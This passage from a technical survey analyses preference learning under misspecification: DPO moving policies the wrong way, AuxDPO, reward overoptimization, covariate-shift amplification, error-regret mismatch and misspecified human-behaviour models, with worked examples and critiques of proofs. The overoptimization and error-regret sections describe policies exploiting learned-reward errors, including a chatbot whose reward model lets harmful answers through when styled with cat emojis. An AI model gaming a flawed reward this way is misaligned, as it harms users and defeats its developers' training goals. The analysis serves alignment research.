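At θ = −0.1, the average is 1.035. Any positive θ gives an average below 1, with a minimum of 0.845 near θ = 1. On the original scale, all of these averages are higher by 1.

Setting the derivative of the loss at θ = 0 to zero shows where the direction changes. DPO moves the wrong way if

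n(1, 3) > 2n(1, 2) + 1.65n(2, 3).

If the other two pairs are equally common, the pair of answers 1 and 3 must make up more than about 65% of the comparisons. The table gives the result for four mixes, with the average reward at β = 1.

| 1 against 2 | 1 against 3 | 2 against 3 | βθ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | −0.49 | 1.19 |
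| 10% | 10% | 80% | −1.21 | 1.51 |

The data in the first row have no flaws. Ana makes unlimited comparisons, and her only inconsistency is the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model. The optimizer finds the exact minimum of the loss. Other researchers had shown that individual DPO training steps can lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Here the final policy gives the best answer a lower probability than it had before training, and gives a worse answer a higher one.

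In Shi and colleagues' example, DPO leaves the policy at its starting point because symmetric rewards cancel exactly. Gopalan and colleagues' example has no such symmetry, and DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. Their example also shows that a common coverage condition does not prevent this failure. The condition holds because the starting policy gives every answer a probability of one third, so no policy can make any answer more than three times as likely. But the failure comes from which pairs Ana compares, and the condition concerns which answers the starting policy can produce.

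Two-stage RLHF avoids the failure if its reward model can represent all three rewards. It then learns them correctly from any of the four mixes and chooses the policy with the highest penalized value V. The starting policy has no penalty, so its V equals its average reward, 1. The chosen policy's V is therefore at least 1, and its average reward must be at least 1 too, because the penalty cannot raise V above the average reward. But if the reward model is as limited as the policy, RLHF fails in the same way as DPO.

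### Drawing the pairs from the policy

Gopalan and colleagues first describe a dataset whose answers come from the reference policy. If that policy were uniform, all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction, as the second row of the table shows. Their counterexample works only if some pairs are compared much more often than others.

Sampling comparisons from the reference policy does not always solve the problem, though. Suppose three responses have true rewards 0, 1 and 10, and the policy is proportional to e^(θφ), with φ = 0, 1 and 0.35 respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform and all pairs are equally common. DPO then returns βθ ≈ 0.21. With β = 2.1, this gives θ ≈ 0.1, and the average reward falls from 3.667 under the reference policy to 3.649.

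Whether DPO raises or lowers θ here depends on how often each answer beats a random answer from the reference policy. The third answer is worth ten times as much as the second but wins only about twice as often, 83% of the time compared with 41%. Raising θ increases the second answer's probability the most and somewhat reduces the third's, which improves the policy's win rate but lowers its average reward.

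### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, aims for the policy that RLHF would choose if it knew the true reward, without training a separate reward model. They start by approximating that policy for large β, when the penalty keeps it close to the reference policy π₀. If θ₀ denotes the parameters of π₀, the best parameters are approximately

θ_RLHF = θ₀ + (1/β)·F⁻¹·E[r*(a)·∇log π₀(a)],

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π₀ ∇log π₀ᵀ over answers from π₀.

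This is the formula for a least-squares regression of the true reward on ∇log π₀, with answers weighted by their probability under π₀. RLHF thus also projects the true reward onto what the policy can represent, but its weights come from the reference policy instead of the comparison counts that DPO uses.

A regression leaves a residual, δ, which satisfies

E[δ(a)·∇log π₀(a)] = 0.

The set of all δ with this property is the null space in the paper's constraint. Adding such a δ to the reward does not change the policy RLHF would choose, to this order of approximation. AuxDPO therefore adds a variable δ(a) to the implicit reward of each answer and minimizes the DPO loss over θ and δ together, subject to the constraint. The implicit reward and δ can jointly represent any reward function, so the model is no longer misspecified. After training, developers keep θ and discard δ.

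In the three-answer example, ∇log π₀ is 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires δ(1) = δ(2). The rewards 1, 2 and 0 then split into −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the policy can express, plus 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which δ accounts for. AuxDPO returns βθ = −0.5 for every mix in the table. The comparisons must still connect all the answers, because if Ana compared only answers 1 and 3, δ alone could explain her choices and any θ would fit equally well.

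Proposition 9 states that for sufficiently large β, AuxDPO's θ is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. This guarantee is weak on its own, because the best θ approaches θ₀ as β grows, and a learner that stayed at θ₀ would eventually meet the same tolerance. The estimates in the proof support the more useful conclusion that for large β, AuxDPO obtains most of the gain available from training, though that gain is small. The error in the approximate objective shrinks like 1/β², while the available gain shrinks like 1/β.

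In the example, the approximation gets worse as β decreases. AuxDPO returns θ = −0.050 for β = 10, where the best value is −0.053, and θ = −0.50 for β = 1, where the best value is about −1.00. The penalized value for β = 1 is still 1.121 out of a possible 1.154, so the method remains useful here well outside the range that the theorem covers. But the theorem does not guarantee this for a language model, whose log-probabilities are not linear in θ.

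Proposition 9 also assumes unlimited data on every pair. In practice, AuxDPO has one extra variable for each answer in the dataset, or 2n variables for n comparisons. The constraint becomes an average over those answers, and this average approximates the original constraint only if the answers come from the reference policy.

With d policy parameters, the constraint consists of d equations. Suppose each answer appears in only one comparison and the gradients have no special structure. If 2n is at most d, as is usual for a large language model, the only exact solution is δ = 0 and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. If n is at least d, the extra variables can fit every comparison by themselves, and the loss doesn't determine θ.

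Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a penalty when d is large, and they also keep δ from becoming zero. The penalty is reasonable because even a δ that satisfies the original constraint would satisfy the sample version only approximately. But the outcome depends on the penalty weights and the optimizer, which Proposition 9 does not cover. AuxDPO did outperform DPO in the paper's language-model experiments, so the method may work for reasons that the proposition does not capture.

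### Why another analysis favours DPO

Nika and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, a true reward outside the linear class leaves RLHF with a constant error, while DPO can make its suboptimality gap G vanish by lowering β as the data grows. The two analyses differ in almost every respect:

| | Nika and colleagues | Gopalan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is misspecified | The linear reward class | The implicit rewards of the policy class |
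| Optimal penalized policy π_β | In the policy class, by assumption | Usually outside it |
| β | Falls like 1/√n | Large |
| Data | n comparisons | Unlimited comparisons |
| Result | An upper bound on G | A fall in average true reward |

The second row resolves the conflict. As shown earlier, DPO is correctly specified if the policy class contains π_β, even when every linear reward model is misspecified. Its projection then recovers the true reward for any mix of comparisons that connects all the answers. In the three-answer example, the policy class does not contain π_β, so Nika and colleagues' favourable result does not apply.

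The difference in β does not explain the conflict. At large β the two results are compatible, but only because the upper bound is too weak to exclude a fall in reward. In the three-answer example, the penalty alone can add β·ln 3 to the bound, which exceeds the largest possible loss, 2, when β is above 1.82.

The failure persists at small β. Gopalan and colleagues use large β to justify a linear approximation of the implicit reward, but in their example the implicit reward is exactly linear up to a constant, so the mix of comparisons determines βθ regardless of β. With 80% of the comparisons between answers 1 and 3, θ = 0.31/β. As β falls, θ grows and the policy approaches always giving answer 1. Its average reward approaches 1, although always giving answer 2 would yield 2. The gap from the best policy's reward stays at about 1 no matter how Ana's developers tune β or how many comparisons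 they collect in these proportions.

Nika and colleagues state a bound that allows π_β to lie outside the log-linear class, but its proof has a gap. The proof splits DPO's loss into the distance from DPO's policy to the best log-linear policy, π_θ*, and the distance from π_θ* to π_β. It bounds the first distance using the 1/n rate from the theorem for realizable rewards. Without realizability, however, DPO approaches its weighted projection, which generally differs from π_θ*. In the three-answer example with β = 1 and the 80% mix, the first distance, measured as β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0.54 even with infinite data.

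The bound also hides a large constant. The proof multiplies the divergence between π_θ* and π_β by Y·e^(2B), where Y is the number of possible answers and B is the limit on the size of θ. For three answers and B = 5, this factor is about 66,000. For a language model, Y is the number of possible texts, which is so large that this part of the bound is useful only when the divergence is practically zero.

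### When the preferences do not follow the model

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when the policy class contains every policy, DPO's solution is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The result assumes that every answer has some chance of appearing in the comparisons.

Suppose Ana prefers answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each 70% of the time. If nearly all the sampled answers are copies of answer 2, most of the informative comparisons involve it. Ana usually prefers 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, so DPO ranks the answers 1, 2, 3, with a reward difference of about 0.85 between neighbours. If nearly all are copies of answer 3, the ranking becomes 2, 3, 1. More data makes each ranking more certain, but the two rankings still disagree.

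Cycles like this have no correct ranking, so DPO cannot be said to get the ranking wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a less symmetric example for the reward model in two-stage RLHF. It has two groups of two answers, and the reference policy samples the four answers with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%. A summary of the log-odds in choices between the groups favours the first group, but the Bradley-Terry reward that best fits unlimited comparisons gives the second group a higher average. An analyst who used this summary to measure the bias in the raw preferences would therefore predict the wrong direction for the bias in the learned reward.

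### Two worlds that produce the same choices

In the three-answer example, different comparisons would have fixed the problem. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers biased feedback that could make learning fail whichever comparisons are chosen. Gaikwad compares two possible worlds, + and −, whose rewards differ only on a set of hard questions. In a simplified version, each question has two answers, and the better answer to a hard question in one world is the worse answer in the other.

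Let h be the share of questions that are hard, and s the average reward lost by using the policy that is best for the wrong world. Gaikwad's Theorem 1 states that after n queries, any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

(s/4)·exp(−n·h·κ), with κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε).

Here ε measures how far people's choices on hard questions are from a coin toss. If 5% of questions are hard and ε = 0.1, then κ ≈ 0.081, and after 1,000 queries the bound is about 0.004s. The remedy in Theorem 2 is a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard questions. A learner that uses the oracle and takes a majority vote over the choices on those questions is supposed to reduce the expected loss to η with about ln(s/η)/(2hε²) queries, which is about 3,000 in this example for η = s/20.

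However, the proofs do not match the stated feedback rule, which says that a person picks the better answer to a hard question with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. Suppose ε = 0.1, and answer A is better in world + while answer B is better in world −. People pick A 60% of the time in world +. In world − they pick B 40% of the time, so they again pick A 60% of the time. The two worlds produce identical data, but both proofs use different choice probabilities for them.

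Theorem 1 still holds despite this mistake, because its proof needs only an upper limit on how much the data differ between the two worlds. But its bound is far too weak. A learner that sees the same data in both worlds returns the same policy in both, and any choice that is right in one world is wrong in the other. Its expected loss is therefore at least s/2 in one of the worlds, however many queries it makes.

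Theorem 2 fails. Knowing which questions are hard doesn't help, because a majority vote on them favours A in both worlds.

One can repair both proofs by changing the feedback rule so that people pick A with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. People then pick the better answer more often than not in both worlds, so the feedback is noisy but not misleading. Theorem 1 becomes an ordinary statement about how many noisy choices a learner needs, and has nothing to do with misspecification. Gaikwad describes simulations to illustrate the theorems but reports no results from them.

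Under the original rule, the two-world argument still shows that the true reward can be impossible to identify even when it is one of the learner's candidates, so that realizability holds. This is because a different reward combined with a different human bias explains the same choices, and the learner doesn't know the direction of the bias. Gaikwad suggests using separately adjudicated comparisons to estimate the size of the bias, and these could also reveal its direction.

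Suppose an expert picks the better answer to a hard question 90% of the time in both worlds. By the bound Gaikwad uses for the majority vote, ten expert judgements on hard questions are enough to keep the expected loss below s/20, if the bias has the same direction on all of them. The oracle would then be valuable because it would show which questions are hard. Without it, the expert would have to judge about 200 random questions to cover ten hard ones, and the learner would still have to work out which ten they were.

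## When the learned reward is used on different cases from those it was trained on

The bound on average reward error that holds without realizability covers only the pairs of answers that people compared, but a policy trained on the learned reward can give answers very different from those.

### How optimization finds rare answers

Suppose Ana's true rewards for answers with one, two and three steps are 0, 3 and 2, and the learner models the reward for k steps as θk. Both answers in each pair come from a reference policy that gives one step 50% of the time, two steps 45% and three steps 5%. Among pairs whose answers differ in number of steps, only about 8% compare two steps with three, so the estimate mostly reflects how much Ana prefers two steps to one. With unlimited data, the learner returns θ ≈ 1.91. It then predicts that she prefers three steps to two 87% of the time, but the true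 figure is 27%.

This error matters little on the training data, but it matters more once developers optimize a policy for the learned reward. The penalized policy is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so three-step answers become more common as β falls. The average true reward rises from 1.45 under the reference policy to 2.36 at β = 0.91, then falls towards 2 as the share of three-step answers approaches 100%. The average learned reward rises throughout. Researchers call this pattern overoptimization.

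*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the problem as the alignment counterpart of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not. The new inputs may involve styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious feature that people happened to favor in their choices. Optimization then multiplies an answer's probability by an extra factor of exp((1 − α)s/β). For α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, an answer with s = 1 gains a factor of 7.4 over an equally acceptable answer with s = 0.

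The penalty limits this movement only loosely. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. For β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000.

If some θ in Θ gave the true rewards, unlimited comparisons would make the learned reward correct for rare answers too, provided the data included them. A shift towards rare answers would only increase the number of comparisons needed. Under misspecification, errors on rare pairs can remain even with unlimited data, because those errors add little to the learner's loss.

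### Misspecification amplification

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much this can cost. Their learner sees n inputs x, each with a noisy label whose average is f*(x). From a finite class F it picks the function with the lowest average squared error. F need not contain f*, but some function f̄ in F is within ε of f* at every input. The learner then faces new inputs, none of which is more than C times as likely as it was in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected squared error on them is at most of order

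Cε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n.

The first term comes from misspecification and does not shrink as n grows. The second term is estimation error, and C reduces the effective sample size. Both terms contain C because the new distribution can put up to C times as much weight on the inputs where the learner errs.

Amortila and colleagues use just two functions to show that a better proof could not remove the factor C from the first term, even though f̄ has a squared error of at most ε² on any distribution. With C = 25 and ε = 0.1, for example, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, but all later inputs lie between 0 and 0.04. The labels are fair coin flips, so f* = 0.5 everywhere.

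| Function | Squared error in training | Squared error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 0.6 everywhere | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Spiked: 0.99 up to 0.04, and 0.5 elsewhere | 0.0096 | 0.2401 |

With unlimited data, least squares picks the spiked function because its training error is slightly lower. The spike can have any height below 1, so the error on the new inputs can come arbitrarily close to Cε² = 0.25. Changing the inputs can't make the flat function worse because its error is the same everywhere, while the spiked function's errors are all where the new inputs fall.

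Averaging the two functions doesn't solve the problem. It lowers the new error to about 0.09, which is still nine times the flat function's error. Minimizing the largest deviation from any label can fail even when F contains the true function. For example, if labels equal 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, this method selects a prediction of 0.5 over the correct 0.25. Reweighting the training data to match the new inputs works, but the learner must know the distribution of those inputs.

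### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues' own method needs no information about the new inputs. It scores each candidate f as follows:

1. Take a rival g from F and keep only the training inputs where f and g differ by at least a threshold τ.
2. Add up f's squared errors on those inputs, subtract g's, and divide by n.
3. Repeat this for every rival, and let f's score be the highest result.

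The learner returns the candidate with the lowest score. In symbols,

f̂ = argmin_f max_g (1/n)·Σ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ}·[(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

Let τ = 3ε = 0.3 in the example. The two functions differ by 0.39 on inputs up to 0.04 and by only 0.1 elsewhere, so only inputs up to 0.04 count. The spiked function's perfect fit elsewhere no longer offsets its errors on these inputs. Its score is 0.04 × (0.2401 − 0.01) ≈ 0.009, while the flat function scores 0, so the learner returns the flat one.

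The same reasoning works for any class. Wherever f differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, f is wrong by at least 2ε and f̄ by at most ε. On the inputs that count, f therefore cannot beat f̄ except through noise in the labels. A candidate with a low score can be wrong by more than 4ε only on a small share of inputs, and this gives an expected squared error on the new inputs of at most

17ε² + O(C·log(|F|/δ)/n).

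The factor C no longer multiplies the misspecification term. This lowers the limit in the example from 0.25 to 0.17, but the guarantee improves on Cε² only when C exceeds 17. The large constant partly reflects error the learner can actually make. If the spike were at 0.89, the functions would differ by less than 0.3 everywhere, both would score 0, and the learner might return the spiked one, with an error of 0.152. With 1,000 candidates, C = 25 and 95% confidence, the paper's constants require about 1.4 million examples to bring the estimation term down to 0.01.

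The learner has to know ε to set τ. Amortila and colleagues also describe a version that tries a range of thresholds and achieves almost the same guarantee without knowing ε. Setting τ = 2ε reduces the 17 to 10, but the estimation term then shrinks only as 1/√n. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the filter makes the objective neither smooth nor convex, and Amortila and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm.

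The assumption that f̄ is close to f* at every input is also essential. If the best function in F is close to f* only on average over the training data, no method that returns a member of F can avoid amplification in general. The root-mean-square approximation error A is therefore too weak a measure here, because it covers only the compared pairs.

### What changes with comparisons

These theorems concern squared error on observed values, and Amortila and colleagues leave other loss functions to future work. A reward learner instead observes choices and usually minimizes log loss.

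Maximizing the learned reward can still amplify a small error into a large loss. Suppose every answer has a true reward of 0, except for the 0.1% written in an unusual style, which have a reward of −1.7. One candidate reward function is 0.1 too high for a random half of the answers and 0.1 too low for the rest. The other is correct for ordinary answers but gives unusual ones +1.7. If the pairs being compared are drawn at random, the first candidate's expected log loss is 0.00249 above the minimum and the second's is 0.00235 above it. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the second, even with unlimited data. A policy that maximizes the second candidate always uses the unusual style and loses 1.7 in true reward, while one that maximizes the first loses nothing.

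Log loss can make amplification worse, because it grows only linearly when the error in a reward difference is large. Suppose unusual answers were as good as the rest and made up 0.01% of the total. The second candidate could then overrate them by about 26 and the learner would still choose it. If the learner could minimize squared error in reward differences instead, the most it could overrate them by would be 10. Limiting the size of the rewards rules out such extreme errors.

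The remedy also works for choices if the learner fits σ(η_θ) to them with disagreement-based regression instead of log loss. Each choice is an observed value of 1 or 0 whose average is the true choice probability, so Amortila and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged, with pairs as inputs. The theorem bounds the error in choice probabilities, which must then be converted into error in reward differences. Let ε_η be the largest error of the best candidate in any reward difference. The slope of σ is at most 1/4 and at least g, so with unlimited data the squared error in reward differences on the new pairs is at most 17ε_η²/(16g²).

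Dividing by g² weakens this guarantee. When Ana's reward differences lie between −2 and 2, g is 0.105 and the root-mean-square error can be almost ten times ε_η. The corresponding bound for maximum likelihood is Cε_η²/(4g), so the new guarantee is better only when C exceeds about 40. C can easily be that large for pairs, because if both answers come from the new policy, it can be the square of the ratio for single answers.

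To prove a guarantee for log loss, one must first show that a candidate far from f̄ on some pair also fits that pair worse. This follows from the earlier bounds on the divergence if τ is at least (1 + 1/(2√g))·ε_η. One must then show that average differences in log loss on a finite sample are close enough to their expected values, with constants that don't become enormous as g shrinks. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows why results for bounded errors don't automatically extend to log loss. For models that generate H tokens in sequence, a context of probability ϱ adds at most 2ϱ to a bounded measure of error, but can add about ϱH to the log loss. Maximum likelihood may then fit common contexts worse in order to fit a rare one, which is the reverse of what happens to the unusual answers above.

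*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different advantage of comparisons. The learner observes numerical rewards for several answers to each prompt and fits either the rewards themselves or the differences between them. They assume that the true reward is a function in the class plus an arbitrary term b(x) that depends only on the prompt. For a finite class, the error bound for fitting rewards includes twice the approximation error, but the bound for fitting differences doesn't include it because b(x) cancels.

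They also tested the two methods on answers from a small language model, using three existing reward models as the true rewards. With 512 scored answers per prompt, fitting differences reduced the lost reward by 10% to 24%. But fitting the rewards themselves worked better in simulations without b(x), where few pairs contained answers of different value.

b(x) already cancels out in a Bradley-Terry learner, so this theorem doesn't help when the reward differences themselves lie outside the class. Lee and colleagues leave the logistic loss and weaker assumptions to future work.

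### A penalty that grows with the number of features

C is finite only if the data include every answer the new policy might give. Linear rewards seem to need much less coverage, because a few well-chosen answers determine all d parameters and hence the reward of every other answer, but this extrapolation adds error under misspecification.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider a learner that picks answers one at a time and sees their exact rewards, which are within ε of a linear function of d features. When d is large, one can find far more than d unit vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Suppose these are the answers' feature vectors, and one answer has a reward of 1 while all others have 0. If θ equals the best answer's feature vector, it predicts exactly 1 for that answer and almost 0 for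 the rest. A good linear approximation therefore exists whichever answer is best, so seeing a reward of 0 for one answer doesn't help the learner tell which of the others is best, and on average it has to try about half of the answers.

More generally, for some feature sets, finding an answer within δ of the best takes at least

½·exp((d − 1)/8·(ε/δ)²)

queries. By contrast, least squares on at most 4d·log log d + 16 suitable answers always finds one within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. Lee and colleagues' language model supplied 3,072 features. For that d, about 26,000 queries are enough to get within 159ε, but in the worst case getting within 4ε takes at least 13 billion. For rewards between 0 and 1, the first guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.006.

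These lower bounds also apply to comparisons. A learner can simulate Ana's choice by querying two exact rewards and flipping a biased coin, so a method based on comparisons needs at least half as many comparisons as the bound requires queries.

The results build on *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), who study H successive decisions with two options each. These lead to 2^(H−1) possible end states, only one of which has a reward. Linear features approximate the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). But the number of attempts a learner needs to find a policy that earns at least half the possible reward grows exponentially with H, even if the learner knows where every decision leads. Almost any random choice of features makes the problem this hard.

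Both papers stress that ordinary prediction is much easier. Lattimore and colleagues note that when the test and training answers come from the same distribution, least squares has an expected squared error of order d/n + ε², in which d does not multiply ε². Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions, since the learner doesn't know in advance which cases it needs to predict accurately.

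Disagreement-based regression does not contradict these lower bounds. If k answers are equally common in training and the new policy always gives one of them, then C = k, and the estimation term is small only when n is much larger than k. Amortila and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning. With a reasonable amount of data, a learner can avoid amplification if the data cover the cases a policy reaches, but amplification by the square root of a coverage coefficient is unavoidable if they cover only the feature directions. The coverage factor Λ_R in the earlier bounds on lost reward measures this weaker coverage of feature directions.

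All of this describes the worst case. In household advice, similar answers tend to have similar value, so a reward function that makes one answer good and millions of others worthless is unlikely.

### Low error and high regret

A learned reward function with very low average error can still produce a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They define a data distribution D as safe if every learned reward with an average error of at most e on D leads to a policy with regret below s. Error is measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy in expected return, as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies.

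They prove that any distribution D that gives every case some probability is safe for small enough e. For a single prompt and no penalty, it is enough that e < s·D_min/√2, where D_min is the probability of the rarest answer. If D_min is one in a million and s = 0.1, e must be below 0.00000007 to meet this condition. A better proof could raise this limit by at most a factor of √2.

For a fixed e, many distributions are unsafe. If the answers a bad policy gives make up less than a share e of the data, a learned reward can rate those answers highest, be correct everywhere else, and still have an average error below e. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to refuse harmful requests, except when the harmful answer has a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are at least 1/e bad policies with no answers in common (for e = 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful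 answer), every distribution is unsafe, because the data cannot contain enough of all of them.

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF with comparisons, provided that for every prompt the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. The penalty fails because it grows only logarithmically as an answer becomes rarer under the reference policy. With β = 0.1, if an answer has a reference probability of one in a million, a learned reward 1.6 higher than that of the other answers is enough for the trained policy to give it 90% of the time. Yet an error of 1.6 on that answer adds only 0.0000016 to the average reward error.

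These arguments all hold without misspecification. The learner's candidates may include both the true reward and one that differs from it only on a rare style. If the style appears in one answer in a million, there is an 82% chance that 100,000 random pairs contain no example of it, in which case the two candidates fit the data equally well. Under realizability, more data eventually brings the error below any level considered safe, provided D covers every answer, but the error may level off above the safe level if the model is misspecified.

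The definition of safety is strict, because one bad reward function makes a distribution unsafe even if no training method would return it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They show that when there is no penalty, the safe distributions are exactly the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, but computing these inequalities requires the true reward.

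### Reweighting the comparisons

During RLHF, unlike in Amortila and colleagues' setting, developers do know the new distribution, because it is their own policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this to refit the reward model as the policy changes, without new comparisons. They assume from the start that the true parameters lie outside Θ, so the best in-class parameters depend on which pairs people compare. In the refit, they multiply the loss on a pair (y₁, y₂) by

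w = π(y₁|x)·π(y₂|x)/(π₁(y₁|x)·π₁(y₂|x)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ the policy that produced the data. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refitted parameters have an expected loss on those pairs that exceeds the lowest in Θ by at most

4W·ℜ_n + W·M·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

Here W is the largest weight, M is the largest possible loss on a pair, and ℜ_n measures how well reward functions in the class can fit random noise. For parameters of limited size, ℜ_n goes to zero as n grows.

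The bound compares the refitted parameters with the best in-class parameters for the current policy. As in agnostic PAC learning, it does not limit how far those best in-class parameters are from the true reward, and Ackermann and colleagues state that the procedure need not reach an optimal policy. W can also reach e^20, or about 490 million, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1.

Ana's rewards of 0, 3 and 2 show the best that reweighting can achieve. If developers refit θ after every small change in the policy, the comparison between two-step and three-step answers gains weight as three-step answers become common. The policy stops changing when the refitted θ is zero. It then gives one step 9% of the time, two steps 53% and three steps 39%, for an average reward of 2.35. The best policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(θk) reaches 2.36, while optimizing the original estimate without a penalty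 gives 2. Without reweighting, a penalty with β = 0.91 would do just as well, but choosing that value requires knowing the true rewards. No refitting of θ can produce a policy that always gives two steps, which would earn 3.

In their experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a separate reward model in place of human judges. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter language model, the trained policy's summaries beat reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard RLHF and 73.6% after two refits of the reward model used in training. But the method also changes the penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with standard RLHF, 67.5% with the new penalty alone, 68.6% with the full method and one refit, and 71.7% with the full method and two refits.

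The experiments are also a poor test of the theorem. To reduce variance, Ackermann and colleagues cap the weights at 10 and then raise them to the power 0.001, so no weight exceeds 1.003. A pair that is e^100 times less likely under the current policy than under the original one still gets a weight of about 0.9.

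## Bounds and impossibility results when the model of the human is wrong

Most of the bounds so far assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model for their true rewards. In case 3, people choose differently. For example, Ana picks at random one time in five, and the learner returns 0.74 instead of 1. Since θ* still lies in Θ, a theorem can bound ‖θ̂ − θ*‖ directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls a wrong behaviour model "behavioural misspecification" and uses "statistical misspecification" for function classes too small to contain their target, as in cases 1 and 2.

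Much of the theory comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches a person act and infers the person's reward from the actions. In situation s, the person takes action a with probability h*(a|s; θ*). The learner instead assumes some h(a|s; θ) and returns the θ that makes the observed actions most probable. Comparisons are the special case in which s is a pair of answers and a is the choice between them.

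### A tiny modelling error with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of h* from h, in the worst situation and for the worst θ. Their Theorem 2 concerns continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For every assumed model, every dataset and every ε > 0, there is a true behaviour h* within ε of the model for which

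‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ · sup ‖θ − θ′‖²,

where the supremum is over all pairs in Θ. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the learner on the dataset to find θ̂, and pick a θ* far from it.
2. Let the person behave exactly as the model predicts for every parameter except θ*.
3. For θ*, raise the probability density in an interval of width δ around each observed action, until these actions are the most likely ones.
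4. Make δ small enough to bring the divergence below ε. For n actions, a δ of order ε/n is enough.

In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, actions a lie between 0 and 1 and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a person with θ near 1 prefers large actions and one with θ near 0 prefers small ones. If the dataset is the single action 0.99, the learner infers a θ near 1. Suppose θ* is near 0, but in an interval of width 10⁻¹³ around 0.99 the density of the person's actions is a billion times higher than the model predicts. The person picks an action from this interval about once in 17,000 tries, and the divergence is only 0.0012.

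The factor of ½ in the theorem is slightly wrong. If Θ = [0, 1] and θ̂ = 0.5, no θ* in Θ has a squared distance from θ̂ above ¼. The triangle inequality guarantees only that some θ* is at least half the diameter of Θ away from θ̂, and squaring that distance gives a factor of ¼.

Hong and colleagues require every observed action to be the most likely one under h*, but this does not rule out unlucky samples as intended. Suppose Ana has θ* = 1, chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and compares 100 pairs, each with a two-step and a one-step answer. Her most probable sequence of choices is to pick the two-step answer all 100 times, but the probability of that sequence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The sequence would also push the estimate to the edge of Θ, even though the model is correct. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is adversarial and that its dataset may be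 unrepresentative.

This construction doesn't work with comparisons, because a pair offers only two actions and leaves no narrow interval in which to hide a change. If the divergence is below 0.001, each choice probability changes by at most 2.2 percentage points.

### A bound for log-concave behaviour

Theorem 3 of the same paper gives a positive result. It assumes strong log-concavity: for every situation and action, −log h and −log h* curve upwards in θ, with a second derivative of at least c in every direction. Let K be the divergence of h* from h at θ*, averaged over the situations that the person encounters. The theorem states that

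E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ 2K/c.

The proof applies the curvature condition twice. Let ℓ be the average loss on the dataset under the assumed model, and ℓ* the average loss under the true one. Since θ̂ minimizes ℓ and θ* is assumed to minimize ℓ*,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)(ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂)) and ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)(ℓ*(θ̂) − ℓ*(θ*)).

Hong and colleagues add the two right-hand sides and regroup the terms. This gives the average of log(h*/h) at θ*, whose expected value is K, minus the same average at θ̂. They treat the second average as a divergence too and drop it because divergences cannot be negative.

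That last step fails because the actions come from a person with parameter θ*, not θ̂. Suppose a person reports numbers normally distributed with mean θ* and variance 1, while the learner assumes the mean is θ + b. Then c = 1 and K = b²/2. With unlimited data the learner returns θ* − b, and the term that the proof drops is −b²/2. The theorem holds in this example only because adding the two inequalities bounds twice the squared error, and the proof doesn't use that factor of 2.

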